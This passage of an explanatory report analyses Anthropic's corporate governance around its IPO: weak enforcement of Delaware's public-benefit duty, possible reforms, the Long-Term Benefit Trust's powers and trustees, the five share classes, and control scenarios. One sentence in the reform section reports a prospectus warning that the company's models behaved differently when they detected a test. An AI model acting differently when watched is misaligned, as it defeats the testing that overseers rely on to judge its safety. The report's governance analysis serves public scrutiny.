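Even if a stockholder overcame these obstacles and proved that an AI developer's directors ignored the danger to the public, damages would be unlikely, because section 365(c) and the usual charter waivers shield directors who have no conflict of interest. Cook thought it conceivable that directors who "utterly failed to attempt to" balance had acted in bad faith, but noted that section 365(c) would probably still protect them from damages. The same section makes it easier for the company to cover their legal costs. Any damages in a derivative suit would go to the company rather than to the people at risk.

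A court could also declare that the directors had breached their duty, block a transaction, or tell the board to decide again. Such orders would be more useful for AI safety than damages because a court could issue them before the harm occurs. But they require a breach, and directors protected by section 365(b) have by definition not committed one. The lack of a breach also protects anyone accused of helping the directors. In the MPower case, the stockholders' claim against the two funds failed automatically once the claim against the directors failed. An investor or computing supplier that pressed an AI developer's board to launch early would have the same protection.

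Courts may also be too slow. The MPower stockholders sued in August 2025, more than four months after the company signed the deal. The court refused their request for an accelerated schedule and ruled almost a year after they sued. An AI developer can release a model and replace it in that time. Judges can act within days in an emergency, but a stockholder would have to learn of the planned release in time and persuade the judge that it would probably breach the directors' duties, which the MPower ruling makes difficult.

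Even a successful suit might change little. A court that found the board had done no balancing could order it to do so. The directors could then read the safety team's results, discuss them briefly and approve the same release, and section 365(b) would now protect them.

### Reports, and how other laws compare

Customers, employees and the public might pressure a company without going to court if they knew how it had balanced their interests. But Delaware requires PBCs to report only to their stockholders and does not require them to publish the report, so outsiders cannot easily check how many comply.

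In states that require a public report every year, anyone can check whether a company has published one. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by law professor J. Haskell Murray, found that fewer than one in ten of the benefit corporations it examined had complied. Many early benefit corporations were small private businesses, and some may not have known about the rule. A company of Anthropic's size, with a large legal staff and public investors, is much less likely to overlook it. The finding is still a reason to be cautious about relying on reports that no official collects, since most of the companies failed to meet even a simple duty to post a document.

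Many of those states based their laws on a model statute promoted by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for their social performance. The model is stricter than Delaware law about a company's purpose and reporting. A company must seek a positive effect on society and the environment as a whole, so an AI developer could not meet the requirement just by supporting a narrow cause such as local theater. The company must also publish an annual report that measures its performance against an independent body's standard.

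The model law does much less to widen the right to sue. Any director can sue, as can holders of 2% of the shares, and the charter can extend the right to others. A founder could write a charter that lets a safety organization sue. Delaware's section 367 seems to rule out such a provision, because it bars any suit to enforce the duty to balance unless the plaintiffs own enough stock. The model law excludes money damages for failing to create a public benefit and gives the intended beneficiaries no right to sue.

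Britain's community interest companies, by contrast, are overseen by a public regulator. Parliament created this form in 2004 for social enterprises such as community shops and care providers. Before a company can register, the regulator decides whether it would benefit the community. Each company files a public report every year. If something goes seriously wrong, the regulator can investigate, sue in the company's name, remove a director or appoint a manager to run the business.

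| | Delaware PBC | Model benefit corporation law | UK community interest company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can enforce the public purpose | Stockholders above the threshold | Holders of 2%, directors, and anyone the charter names | A public regulator |
| Report | To stockholders, at least every two years | Public, every year | Public, every year |
| Outside standard | Optional | Required for the report | The regulator's test of community benefit |
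| Special limits on dividends and assets | None | None | Yes |

The British form would not suit a leading AI developer because it caps the dividends that private investors can receive and prevents owners from taking the company's assets. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its IPO and the private share sale alongside it, according to Zinner, and investors would hardly have paid that for shares with capped returns. But a legislature could let investors in a PBC keep all the profits and still appoint an official to check that the board takes the public's interests seriously. That official would need much more technical knowledge than someone who oversees community shops.

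### Should more people be able to enforce it?

The most direct reform would let people sue if the company's conduct materially affects them. These people have a motive to sue that investors lack. But a widely used AI model affects almost everyone, and in conflicting ways. In the example of the six-month delay, someone worried about a disaster could sue to stop the release, while a patient hoping for faster medical research could sue to stop the delay. A competitor could claim to be affected and sue to slow the company down. Since the delay costs the company $4 billion, the company would have reason to pay a plaintiff a large sum to drop even a weak case. The judge would also have to choose between guesses about the probability of catastrophe.

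A narrower right would cause fewer of these problems. Affected people could sue only if the board had not considered a serious risk at all, and the court could only order the board to consider it. This would rarely stop a determined board, but it would make it risky for directors to avoid hearing from their safety staff. Legislators could further restrict the right to established organizations with relevant expertise, although somebody would then have to decide which ones qualify.

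Attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, are another possible enforcer. They already oversee charities, including the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. An attorney general would not need to own stock to sue and would have no reason to seek a payoff. But the balancing duty is so vague that a hostile official could use it against almost any decision, including refusing a customer for ethical reasons. Delaware's attorney general might instead be too lenient, because the state earns a lot from incorporations and companies can reincorporate elsewhere. That official can already ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, but closing a company is far too drastic a response to a debatable model release.

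A third proposal is to require every PBC to use an outside standard or evaluator, which the Delaware Code leaves optional. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor who discussed the Twitter takeover, makes a related case for AI. He praises Anthropic's safety rules and its openness about particular decisions but calls monitoring the company's greatest challenge (Gadinis 2026). He cites corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders did.

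An outside evaluator would cost a leading developer very little compared with a six-month delay. The harder problems are that experts do not agree on which tests a model must pass to count as safe enough, and that an evaluator paid by the company may be reluctant to fail its models. Evaluators also face the same technical limits as the company. According to Gadinis, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover all the places where customers use them.

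Even so, this looks like the best of the three reforms to try first. Stockholders, attorneys general and judges would need reliable information to enforce the duty, and an evaluator's published findings would provide it. The findings would also make it harder for a manager to keep bad news from the board. Murray's results suggest that the requirement would need a penalty, such as a daily fine for failing to publish.

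### The case for leaving it weak

The main defense of Delaware's approach is that the PBC form is meant to let directors act for the public, not to let judges force them to. Cook quotes Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who wrote in 2014 that balancing interests in good faith should protect directors from liability. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, welcome the MPower ruling for giving boards "significant protection and flexibility". They are partners at a law firm that advises Anthropic, and Simmerman helped design Anthropic's Trust, so they have an interest in the form's success.

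Becoming a PBC is also voluntary. If everyone a PBC affected could sue its directors, many founders would choose an ordinary corporation instead. A legislature could prevent this only by requiring AI developers to become PBCs, and if it had the votes for that, it could probably regulate their products directly.

The best argument for a weak duty is that, as long as only stockholders can sue to enforce it, most complaints will probably be about lost money, as in the MPower case. A rule that makes PBC directors hard to sue therefore mainly protects boards that delay a profitable model, because the stockholders most likely to sue are those who wanted it released. Stricter review by judges, without a wider right to sue, could make directors more cautious about spending stockholders' money on safety.

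This protection makes the duty weaker than it sounds. In its registration statement, Anthropic correctly tells investors that it is "required to balance" the three interests, but a board that keeps careful minutes can meet that requirement while giving the public's safety very little weight. Whether the directors give it more weight depends mostly on who they are and who can remove them.

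## How does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust work?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's directors but cannot give it orders. According to the company's registration statement, they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said it wanted most of the board to answer to someone besides the stockholders. The trustees could, for example, ensure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

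Anthropic first planned a Long-Term Benefit Committee, which it provided for in the documents for its Series A funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. This led Anthropic to replace the planned committee with a trust. At the close of its Series C round in 2023, Anthropic created the Class T shares for the Trust to hold. It also gave investors in that and later rounds a director of their own.

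### A trust without beneficiaries

Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust under section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code. This section allows a trust for any declared purpose that is possible to achieve, even if the purpose is not charitable and no identifiable person benefits. Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustee misuses it, as grandchildren could if their grandmother had left them money in trust. Anthropic's Trust has no beneficiaries of this kind.

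The Trust's purpose matches the company's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the same three interests that its directors have to weigh, including the stockholders'. They therefore have to consider more than safety. Trustees might breach their duty by electing a board determined to bankrupt the company out of caution, or by ignoring a serious danger to the public. Including the stockholders' interests probably also prevents the Trust from qualifying as a charity, a status that would have brought it under an attorney general's supervision.

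Someone must be able to hold the trustees to the trust's purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2019), which reproduces the wording in force before 2025, the trust's terms can name a person to enforce it. If nobody named is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery appoints someone. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trust agreement gives the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of its equity for long enough. Morley and colleagues do not specify the amount or the period. A holding period would make it harder for a hostile investor to buy a large block of stock and immediately sue the trustees.

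That list does not include people whom Anthropic's models might harm. A stockholder worried about safety could in principle sue trustees who neglected it, but everyone Morley and colleagues mention is either the company itself or has a financial interest in it.

Delaware updated section 3556 in its Trust Act 2025, according to the bank Northern Trust. The new version calls the people who hold this right enforcers. If a trust has no identifiable beneficiaries, an enforcer can take part in agreements to settle disputes or modify the trust without going to court, according to a summary of the bill by the legislation tracker Plural Policy. A trust's own terms can provide otherwise under the text published by Counsel Stack, so how much the change affects Anthropic's Trust depends on the trust agreement.

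### From one director to four

The Class T shares originally gave the Trust the right to elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic said in 2023 that the last step would come within four years. It phased in the rights so that it had time to correct mistakes in an experimental design. It also thought that a company works best with few people to consult when it is young, and needs more checks as it grows and has more effect on society.

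Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). As the last step, the Trust would gain its majority on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised money quickly, and Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference site, puts the date at November 2024. Anthropic later expanded the board to seven and let the Trust elect four.

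The Trust did not always elect directors as soon as it had the right to. The news site Vox had reported that it would elect its first director in the fall of 2023, but Jay Kreps, a technology executive, joined in 2024. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new trustee in January 2026, it said the Trust had elected two directors, Kreps and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. If Longterm Wiki's date is right, the Trust had by then been entitled to elect a third director for more than a year.

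| Director the Trust elected | Background | Time on the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | Technology executive | 2024 to May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Since 2025 |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | In office by October 2026 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Since April 2026 |

Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, worked out that the Trust must have done so, because other stockholders had already filled their own seats.

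In early October 2026 the trustees had still not replaced Kreps, so the board was evenly split between three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders. The latter were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred stockholders had elected. loops reports that the charter let the chief executive break a tie, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the three Trust directors had voted to delay a model for six months of testing and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei could have decided the matter. Anthropic told investors that the Trust's directors would be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, which is true even when one of their seats is empty. The trustees could have ended the even split at any time by filling the seat.

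### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees but do not need their approval. A sixth trustee, a Delaware trust institution, has only administrative powers and is there so that Delaware law and courts govern the Trust.

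| Date | Change | Trustees in office afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny and Zach Robinson become the first trustees | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
| 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
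| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

Based on this record, the Trust has not had all five seats filled since December 2023. Vacancies leave the choice of directors to fewer people, without reducing the number of directors the Trust can elect. With three trustees in office, two could presumably outvote the third.

The trustees' expertise has also changed. In 2023 they included Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control. Of the trustees in October 2026, Shah ran a global health organization, Fontaine ran a national security think tank, Bernanke had chaired the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs was an astrophysicist at Harvard. None came from AI safety research, although the registration statement lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise.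 Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Trustees who can't evaluate a model can still pick sensible directors, but they will depend on other people to tell them whether the board has underestimated a technical danger.

Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as the company repeated when it announced Bernanke's appointment. This removes the most obvious reason to favor profit, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from offering a trustee a job. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust about seven months after joining to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But also barring trustees from working for Anthropic for some years after they leave would protect their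 independence better than a ban on owning stock alone.

### What the trustees can find out

The trustees have much better access to information than ordinary stockholders do. Under their agreement with Anthropic, they can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. These seem to include a safety team's internal messages, or money to hire an outside expert.

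The company can refuse some requests. Morley and colleagues give two examples of permitted reasons: keeping customers' information confidential, and avoiding clearly unreasonable expense or effort that would manifestly exceed the benefit to the Trust. The second exception is narrow. The first could matter more, because evidence that a customer had used a model dangerously might be in the records that the company may withhold. The right to request information also helps only if the trustees know there is something to ask about.

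Anthropic must tell the Trust about certain major actions in advance. Stein-Perlman found that, from July 2024, the company had to give the Trust five days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the votes. He would have preferred a 2% threshold, but said he did not know what downsides that would have for the company. Under the 50% rule, control could change hands through a series of smaller sales without triggering the notice. By 2026, according to loops, the actions requiring notice also included transferring a sufficiently capable AI model.

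These rights give the Trust notice but no veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. As loops and Stein-Perlman describe the charter, the trustees could do so only through the board. They could use the five days to persuade their directors to oppose a transaction, or replace those who refused.

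### Changing the Trust without its consent

The biggest doubt about the Trust before the IPO was how long it would keep its powers if it used them against stockholders' wishes. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the arrangement:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.
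- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe". The company considered the Trust an experiment and did not want to be stuck with a design that failed. The trustees choose their own successors, so without the failsafe nobody else could replace them if they became incompetent, stopped talking to one another or used their votes to help a competitor. The required supermajority would grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more dangerous and the company learned more about how the Trust worked.

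In 2023, neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large a supermajority was needed to override the trustees. Longterm Wiki puts it at 85% of the voting power starting in November 2025, one year after the Trust became entitled to a majority of the board. The site relies on an automated check of Stein-Perlman's post on the charter. The charter also included another way to meet the threshold, which may have been easier than getting 85%.

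An 85% rule lets anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes block a change. Even if all the shares that Amazon and Google held after the IPO had carried votes, the two companies would have had only about a third of the votes they needed, and would have had to win over nearly everyone else, including most of the founders and employees with voting stock. Almost all stockholders might agree to a change if a decision by the trustees had wiped out most of the company's value, but they would be much less likely to agree over a six-month delay that cost a trillion-dollar company $4 billion.

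According to Stein-Perlman's original post, changing the charter's section on the Trust's stock required approval by at least 75% of the board as well as the stockholders' supermajority. On a board of five, that means four votes, so once the Trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have had to support weakening the Trust. On a board of seven, it would mean six votes, including three of the Trust's four directors. The trustees could also remove directors who seemed likely to support such a change.

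The charter's protections would not help if stockholders could change the trust agreement instead. Morley and colleagues wrote that both documents, and the main contracts between Anthropic and the Trust, had the same amendment procedures. If so, the charter's high threshold probably applied to all of them. Outsiders could not confirm this because the trust agreement was secret.

### The argument that the Trust might be powerless

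Stein-Perlman had raised these doubts in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), before he obtained the charter. He argued that if a few large investors could reach the unpublished supermajority threshold, they could abolish the Trust or take away its powers. Even without a vote, the threat of one could lead trustees to avoid doing anything that investors disliked. Anthropic had also not said whether the Trust had elected the director it was supposed to elect in 2023, or who its trustees were at the time.

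He suspected that the terms would embarrass Anthropic, because he thought publishing the trust agreement, or even just the percentages, would otherwise do the company very little harm. He accepted that somebody might need to be able to step in if the Trust collapsed or abused its position. But he objected that Anthropic cited the Trust as a reason to believe the company would put safety before profit while withholding the information people needed to judge that claim.

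One reader replied that "powerless" was a huge overstatement, because limited power is still power. He gave the example of an American president, whose veto Congress can override. He would call the Trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from putting anything ahead of their financial interests, for instance by a simple majority vote, and he thought there was less than a 5% chance that they could. Others answered that a veto gives a president little power if opponents reliably control two thirds of Congress. They also pointed out that OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman but could not make the firing last.

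Another reader suggested that the terms might instead be strong, and that Anthropic might have kept them secret to avoid frightening investors. Stein-Perlman doubted this because Anthropic sometimes boasted about the Trust's independence. He had also never heard anyone at the company give that reason. Anthropic did not officially respond to the argument, but Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works there, told Stein-Perlman that he expected the company to publish more about its governance.

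Stein-Perlman read the charter a few weeks later, which settled part of the dispute. He found nothing bad in it, which he called a small positive update, and after trying to work out who held which shares, he tentatively concluded that the threshold was reasonable. This counts somewhat against his inference from the secrecy, since one of the numbers Anthropic had withheld turned out not to be embarrassing. He had also worried that stockholders could control the Trust through their right to enforce it. Someone independent of Anthropic told him that the right was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, but he did not verify this.

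The January 2026 announcement also confirmed that the Trust had appointed Kreps. But the Trust's practical strength remained uncertain. No trustee had publicly tested the override, and if the threat of an override had deterred trustees from acting, there would be no trace of it.

### The documents still missing in October 2026

Anthropic amended its charter again in September 2026 to prepare for the IPO. In the new version, loops found no provision that would let other stockholders override the Trust. Those stockholders could convert the Trust's stock into ordinary shares only if both the Trust and the holders of a supermajority of several classes of stock agreed. Any mechanism for overriding the trustees therefore had to be in another document, most likely the trust agreement. Anthropic had still not published that agreement, which Stein-Perlman had asked for more than two years earlier.

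The company had also not released a voting agreement to which the Trust appeared to be a party. Stockholders in private companies often use such agreements to promise one another how they will vote, so this one could have mattered as much as the override. It might have required the Trust to elect particular people or a particular kind of director. A third contract, the investors' rights agreement, probably gave some powers to the director the preferred stockholders elected. As late as October 22, the Wall Street Journal described the Trust's terms as undisclosed, even though Anthropic's executives had already begun meeting public investors.

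The registration statement followed four days later with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement as exhibit 99.1, next to an agreement among the founders. The exhibits also include the investors' rights agreement, but Rijo's list does not name the voting agreement. Anthropic announced the Trust about three years before publishing its terms, which it did less than four weeks before the shares began trading. By then Anthropic was also changing who could overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees can do so together under the structure for the IPO.

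## Who controls Anthropic now that its shares are traded?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic's seven co-founders share control of the company, and public investors have almost none. The Trust chooses most directors. The founders have a majority of the general stockholder vote, which elects the other directors and decides most questions put to stockholders. Each group can block some of what the other wants.

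### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) two days before trading began. The amendment's cover page describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, adding up to 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
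| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

Investors in the IPO could buy only Class A shares. By the time the sale closed, they had bought 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), less than 7% of the company.

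Class N shares let business partners own a large part of Anthropic without voting. A Class N share generally turns into a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake on the market, the buyers would gain votes. This would reduce only the other Class A holders' share of the vote, because the Class F share would still carry 50.1%.

This fixed percentage is unusual. Founders of technology companies more often keep control through shares with extra votes, typically ten each, so they lose power as they sell stock or give it away. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each Anthropic co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. After those gifts, the seven would together own about 2% of the company. If their remaining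 shares carried ten votes each, they would have about 17% of the vote, but the Class F share would still give them a majority.

For now, the founders add to that majority with their Class A shares, which make up about 10% of the company. Amazon and Google together own 28%, according to Zinner. Another 5% or so belongs to Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which the company created for charitable giving and other support of its mission. If all the stock held by these three is Class N, at most about two thirds of the company's stock can be Class A. The founders would then have at least 15% of the Class A votes, bringing their share of the general vote to about 57%. They may also keep some votes on stock they give away, since Rijo reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities.

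### How the seven directors get their seats

According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, the Trust has had separate rights to elect four directors since February 2026, but one of the four seats has an extra approval requirement. The Associated Press reports that the Trust nominates that director but cannot appoint or remove him or her without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. This requirement explains why news reports give different counts of the directors the Trust controls. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says that the Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven, while the Associated Press says that it elects only three directly.

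| Seats | Who fills them |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | The Trust alone |
| 1 | The Trust, with the nominating committee's consent |
| 3 | The general stockholder vote, in which the founders have a majority |

The Trust therefore elects a majority of the board only if the committee accepts its choice for the seventh seat. Anthropic allows for this in its filing by writing that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. The seventh director decides any vote on which the other six split evenly.

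Neither side can choose the seventh director alone, but a stalemate hurts the Trust more. If the committee rejected every candidate, the board would have three directors from each side, and the Trust would lose its majority. The board was split this way in early October 2026, when one of the Trust's seats was empty and the charter let the chief executive break ties. If the IPO charter kept that rule, the founders would gain control of most board decisions by leaving the seat empty. But once in office, the seventh director may be the most independent person on the board, because neither side can remove that director alone.

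The founders owe their influence over the committee to a stock exchange exemption. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company has more than half of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder who is its president and board chair, on the committee, which limits the Trust's power over the board.

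Directors elected by the Trust hold important posts. Reed Hastings is the lead independent director, and when Anthropic first filed for the IPO, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee. But it is unclear who has the final say on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board. Delaware law lets a board overrule its executives on business decisions, so four directors could order the six-month delay in the earlier example. But they would need to learn of the release in time, and executives who considered it routine might not ask them.

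### If the founders disagree or leave

The founders' company has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four can control its vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

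If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose 80% of the Class A votes favor a proposal. If the founders' company opposes it, the proposal gets 39.9% of the general vote and fails. If the founders are deadlocked, it gets 80% and passes. The seven founders cannot tie if they all vote yes or no, but if one left or abstained, the other six could split three to three, and public investors could then decide the outcome.

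The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. Five founders would have to leave, which could take decades. As they left, fewer people would control the share. If only three remained, two of them could cast 50.1% of the general vote.

After the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The board will also split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies once commonly used to discourage hostile takeovers. If each group contained one of the three seats, an investor who wanted faster releases and had the support of every Class A holder would need three annual elections to fill them all, and the Trust's four directors would still be on the board. The Class T share has no expiration date, and Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust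 will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Before the IPO, a supermajority of stockholders could end the Trust, as Fortune reported in June 2026. The threshold was probably 85% of the voting power.

Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic planned to give employees special stock so they could cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues after the listing. That stock became Class E, which Popular AI describes as carrying votes on specified protections. Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, but he does not say in his summary how many employees must agree or whether this power includes abolishing the Trust.

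The old 85% rule probably no longer applies in its earlier form. To reach 85% of the general vote, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes in addition to the 50.1% of the general vote they would get from the Class F share. Their own shares provide perhaps 15% to 20% of the Class A votes. Employees would have to own about half of all Class A stock to make up the difference, which is unlikely in a company that has raised so much from outside investors. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can act without investors, Anthropic has either replaced the 85% rule or added an easier route.

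Under an 85% rule based on the general vote, outside investors could not remove the Trust without the founders either, because investors have less than half of that vote. The IPO therefore made the Trust much safer from investors. It may also have made the Trust safer from the founders, depending on the employees.

### Every outside investor opposes the founders

Suppose the founders support the six-month delay, and all the outside investors want to replace the three directors elected by the general vote with people who would release the model immediately. The investors would lose all three elections. They would have at most about 43% of the vote, and they could not outvote the Class F share even if every employee with Class A stock joined them. Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders generally cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote". The investors would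 also lose if they wanted more safety testing and the founders wanted less.

Investors keep a few rights that do not depend on winning a general vote. They can sell their shares, and a group with $2 million of stock can sue over the balancing duty, although the MPower ruling makes such a case hard to win. Delaware law also gives a class of shares, even Class N, its own vote on a charter amendment that would harm that class's special rights. That vote protects investors against being singled out for worse treatment, but it does not let them choose the company's strategy.

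### The Trust wants a new chief executive

The trustees cannot fire Dario Amodei themselves, because the board appoints and removes the chief executive. Removing him would take four of the board's seven votes, so the four Class T directors could replace him if they all agreed, even if the other three objected.

If the Class T directors refused to dismiss Amodei, the trustees could replace three of them without anyone's consent. If the new directors then voted to dismiss him and the three directors elected by the general vote opposed it, the seventh director would decide. The trustees could not remove that director without the consent of a committee on which Amodei's sister sits. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, pointed out this weakness when he told the Associated Press that the trustees might be unable to remove a majority of the board. If the seventh seat were empty, a three-to-three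 vote would leave Amodei in his job.

Even a successful dismissal might not last. If Amodei remained in the founders' company, he would keep his vote on the Class F share, and the founders could elect him to one of the three seats they control. They could also ask employees to help them overrule the Trust, as employees' support helped Sam Altman return to OpenAI after his dismissal. The trustees would have a much stronger position if four of the other founders agreed with them, because those four would then control the Class F share.

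### The founders and employees want to end the Trust

Suppose the Trust's directors have delayed several models, and the founders think the trustees are ruining the company. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders would need the employees' support to act against the Trust, but not the investors'. The Trust's main protection against the founders is therefore that employees can refuse.

Employees understand the models better than investors do, and some may care enough about safety to defend the Trust. But their Class E shares have no financial value, while many also hold ordinary stock or options that could lose value in a long delay. It would be hard for them to vote against their own savings and against the founders, who are their bosses.

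If ending the Trust required a charter amendment, the board would have to propose it, so the Trust's directors could block the founders as long as they had a majority. A provision in the trust agreement might let the founders and employees bypass the board. Stokel-Walker describes any change to the overall structure as very difficult because so many parties have to agree, which is hard to reconcile with a simple vote of founders and employees. Both descriptions could be right if the vote required a large majority of employees.

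Ending the Trust would not by itself end Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. According to the Reuters report, the filing provides for the possible loss of the Class T stock in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired that stock, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions and balance the same three interests, though enforcement would be just as weak.

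If the Trust's four seats then passed to the general vote, the founders could elect the whole board. That board could also propose giving up benefit status, and the founders could approve this on their own unless the charter required more than an ordinary majority or gave employees a vote.

### A bidder offers a large premium

If a bidder offered $125 a share, about 50% above the IPO price, buying all of Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares would cost about $2.1 trillion. A merger would normally need approval from the board and then from a majority of the voting stock. The board could refuse if it thought the bidder would be careless with AI. If the board accepted, the founders could still vote the merger down.

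The bidder might instead buy shares directly from investors. If everyone except the founders sold, the bidder would pay about $1.9 trillion and own about 90% of the company. But the Class F share would keep its 50.1% of the general vote, so the bidder would have only about 45% and could not elect a single director.

A bidder would do better to persuade the founders. At $125, each founder's Class A stock would be worth about $10 billion more than at the IPO price, or $2 billion more after the pledged donations. The trustees would gain nothing from the sale but might be unable to prevent it. If the three directors elected by the founders and the seventh director supported the merger, they would have a majority of the board, and the founders could then approve it as stockholders. The trustees could not change the result by replacing their other three directors. If Anthropic kept the earlier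 notice rule, it would have to warn the Trust before such a sale, but the trustees might still have no way to stop it. A separate employee vote could still block the deal if Class E's voting rights cover sales of the company.

After the Class F share disappears, a bidder who bought most of the Class A stock could eventually elect three directors. The Trust would still fill the other four seats, although one might still require the nominating committee's consent. The founders' departure would make Anthropic's shares easier to buy, but it might also make it easier for the trustees to refuse a sale, because they would no longer face a bloc of directors chosen by the founders.

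### Protection from whom?

Anthropic defends the founders' control by saying that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On this view, investors should have little say because they would push the company to release models sooner and spend less on safety. The founders can ignore such pressure as long as they stay united. If the six-month delay cost the firm $4 billion, each founder would lose about $56 million from a stake worth $20 billion at the IPO price, so they could afford to be cautious. Investors could not remove the founders' directors for that caution.

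Investors do not necessarily lose money by giving up control. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that went public since 1980. Over three years, the shares of those with more than one class of stock beat those of comparable companies by about 19 percentage points, while the shares of those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not prove that founder control caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand extra votes. The figures also do not measure whether the companies avoided harming other people.

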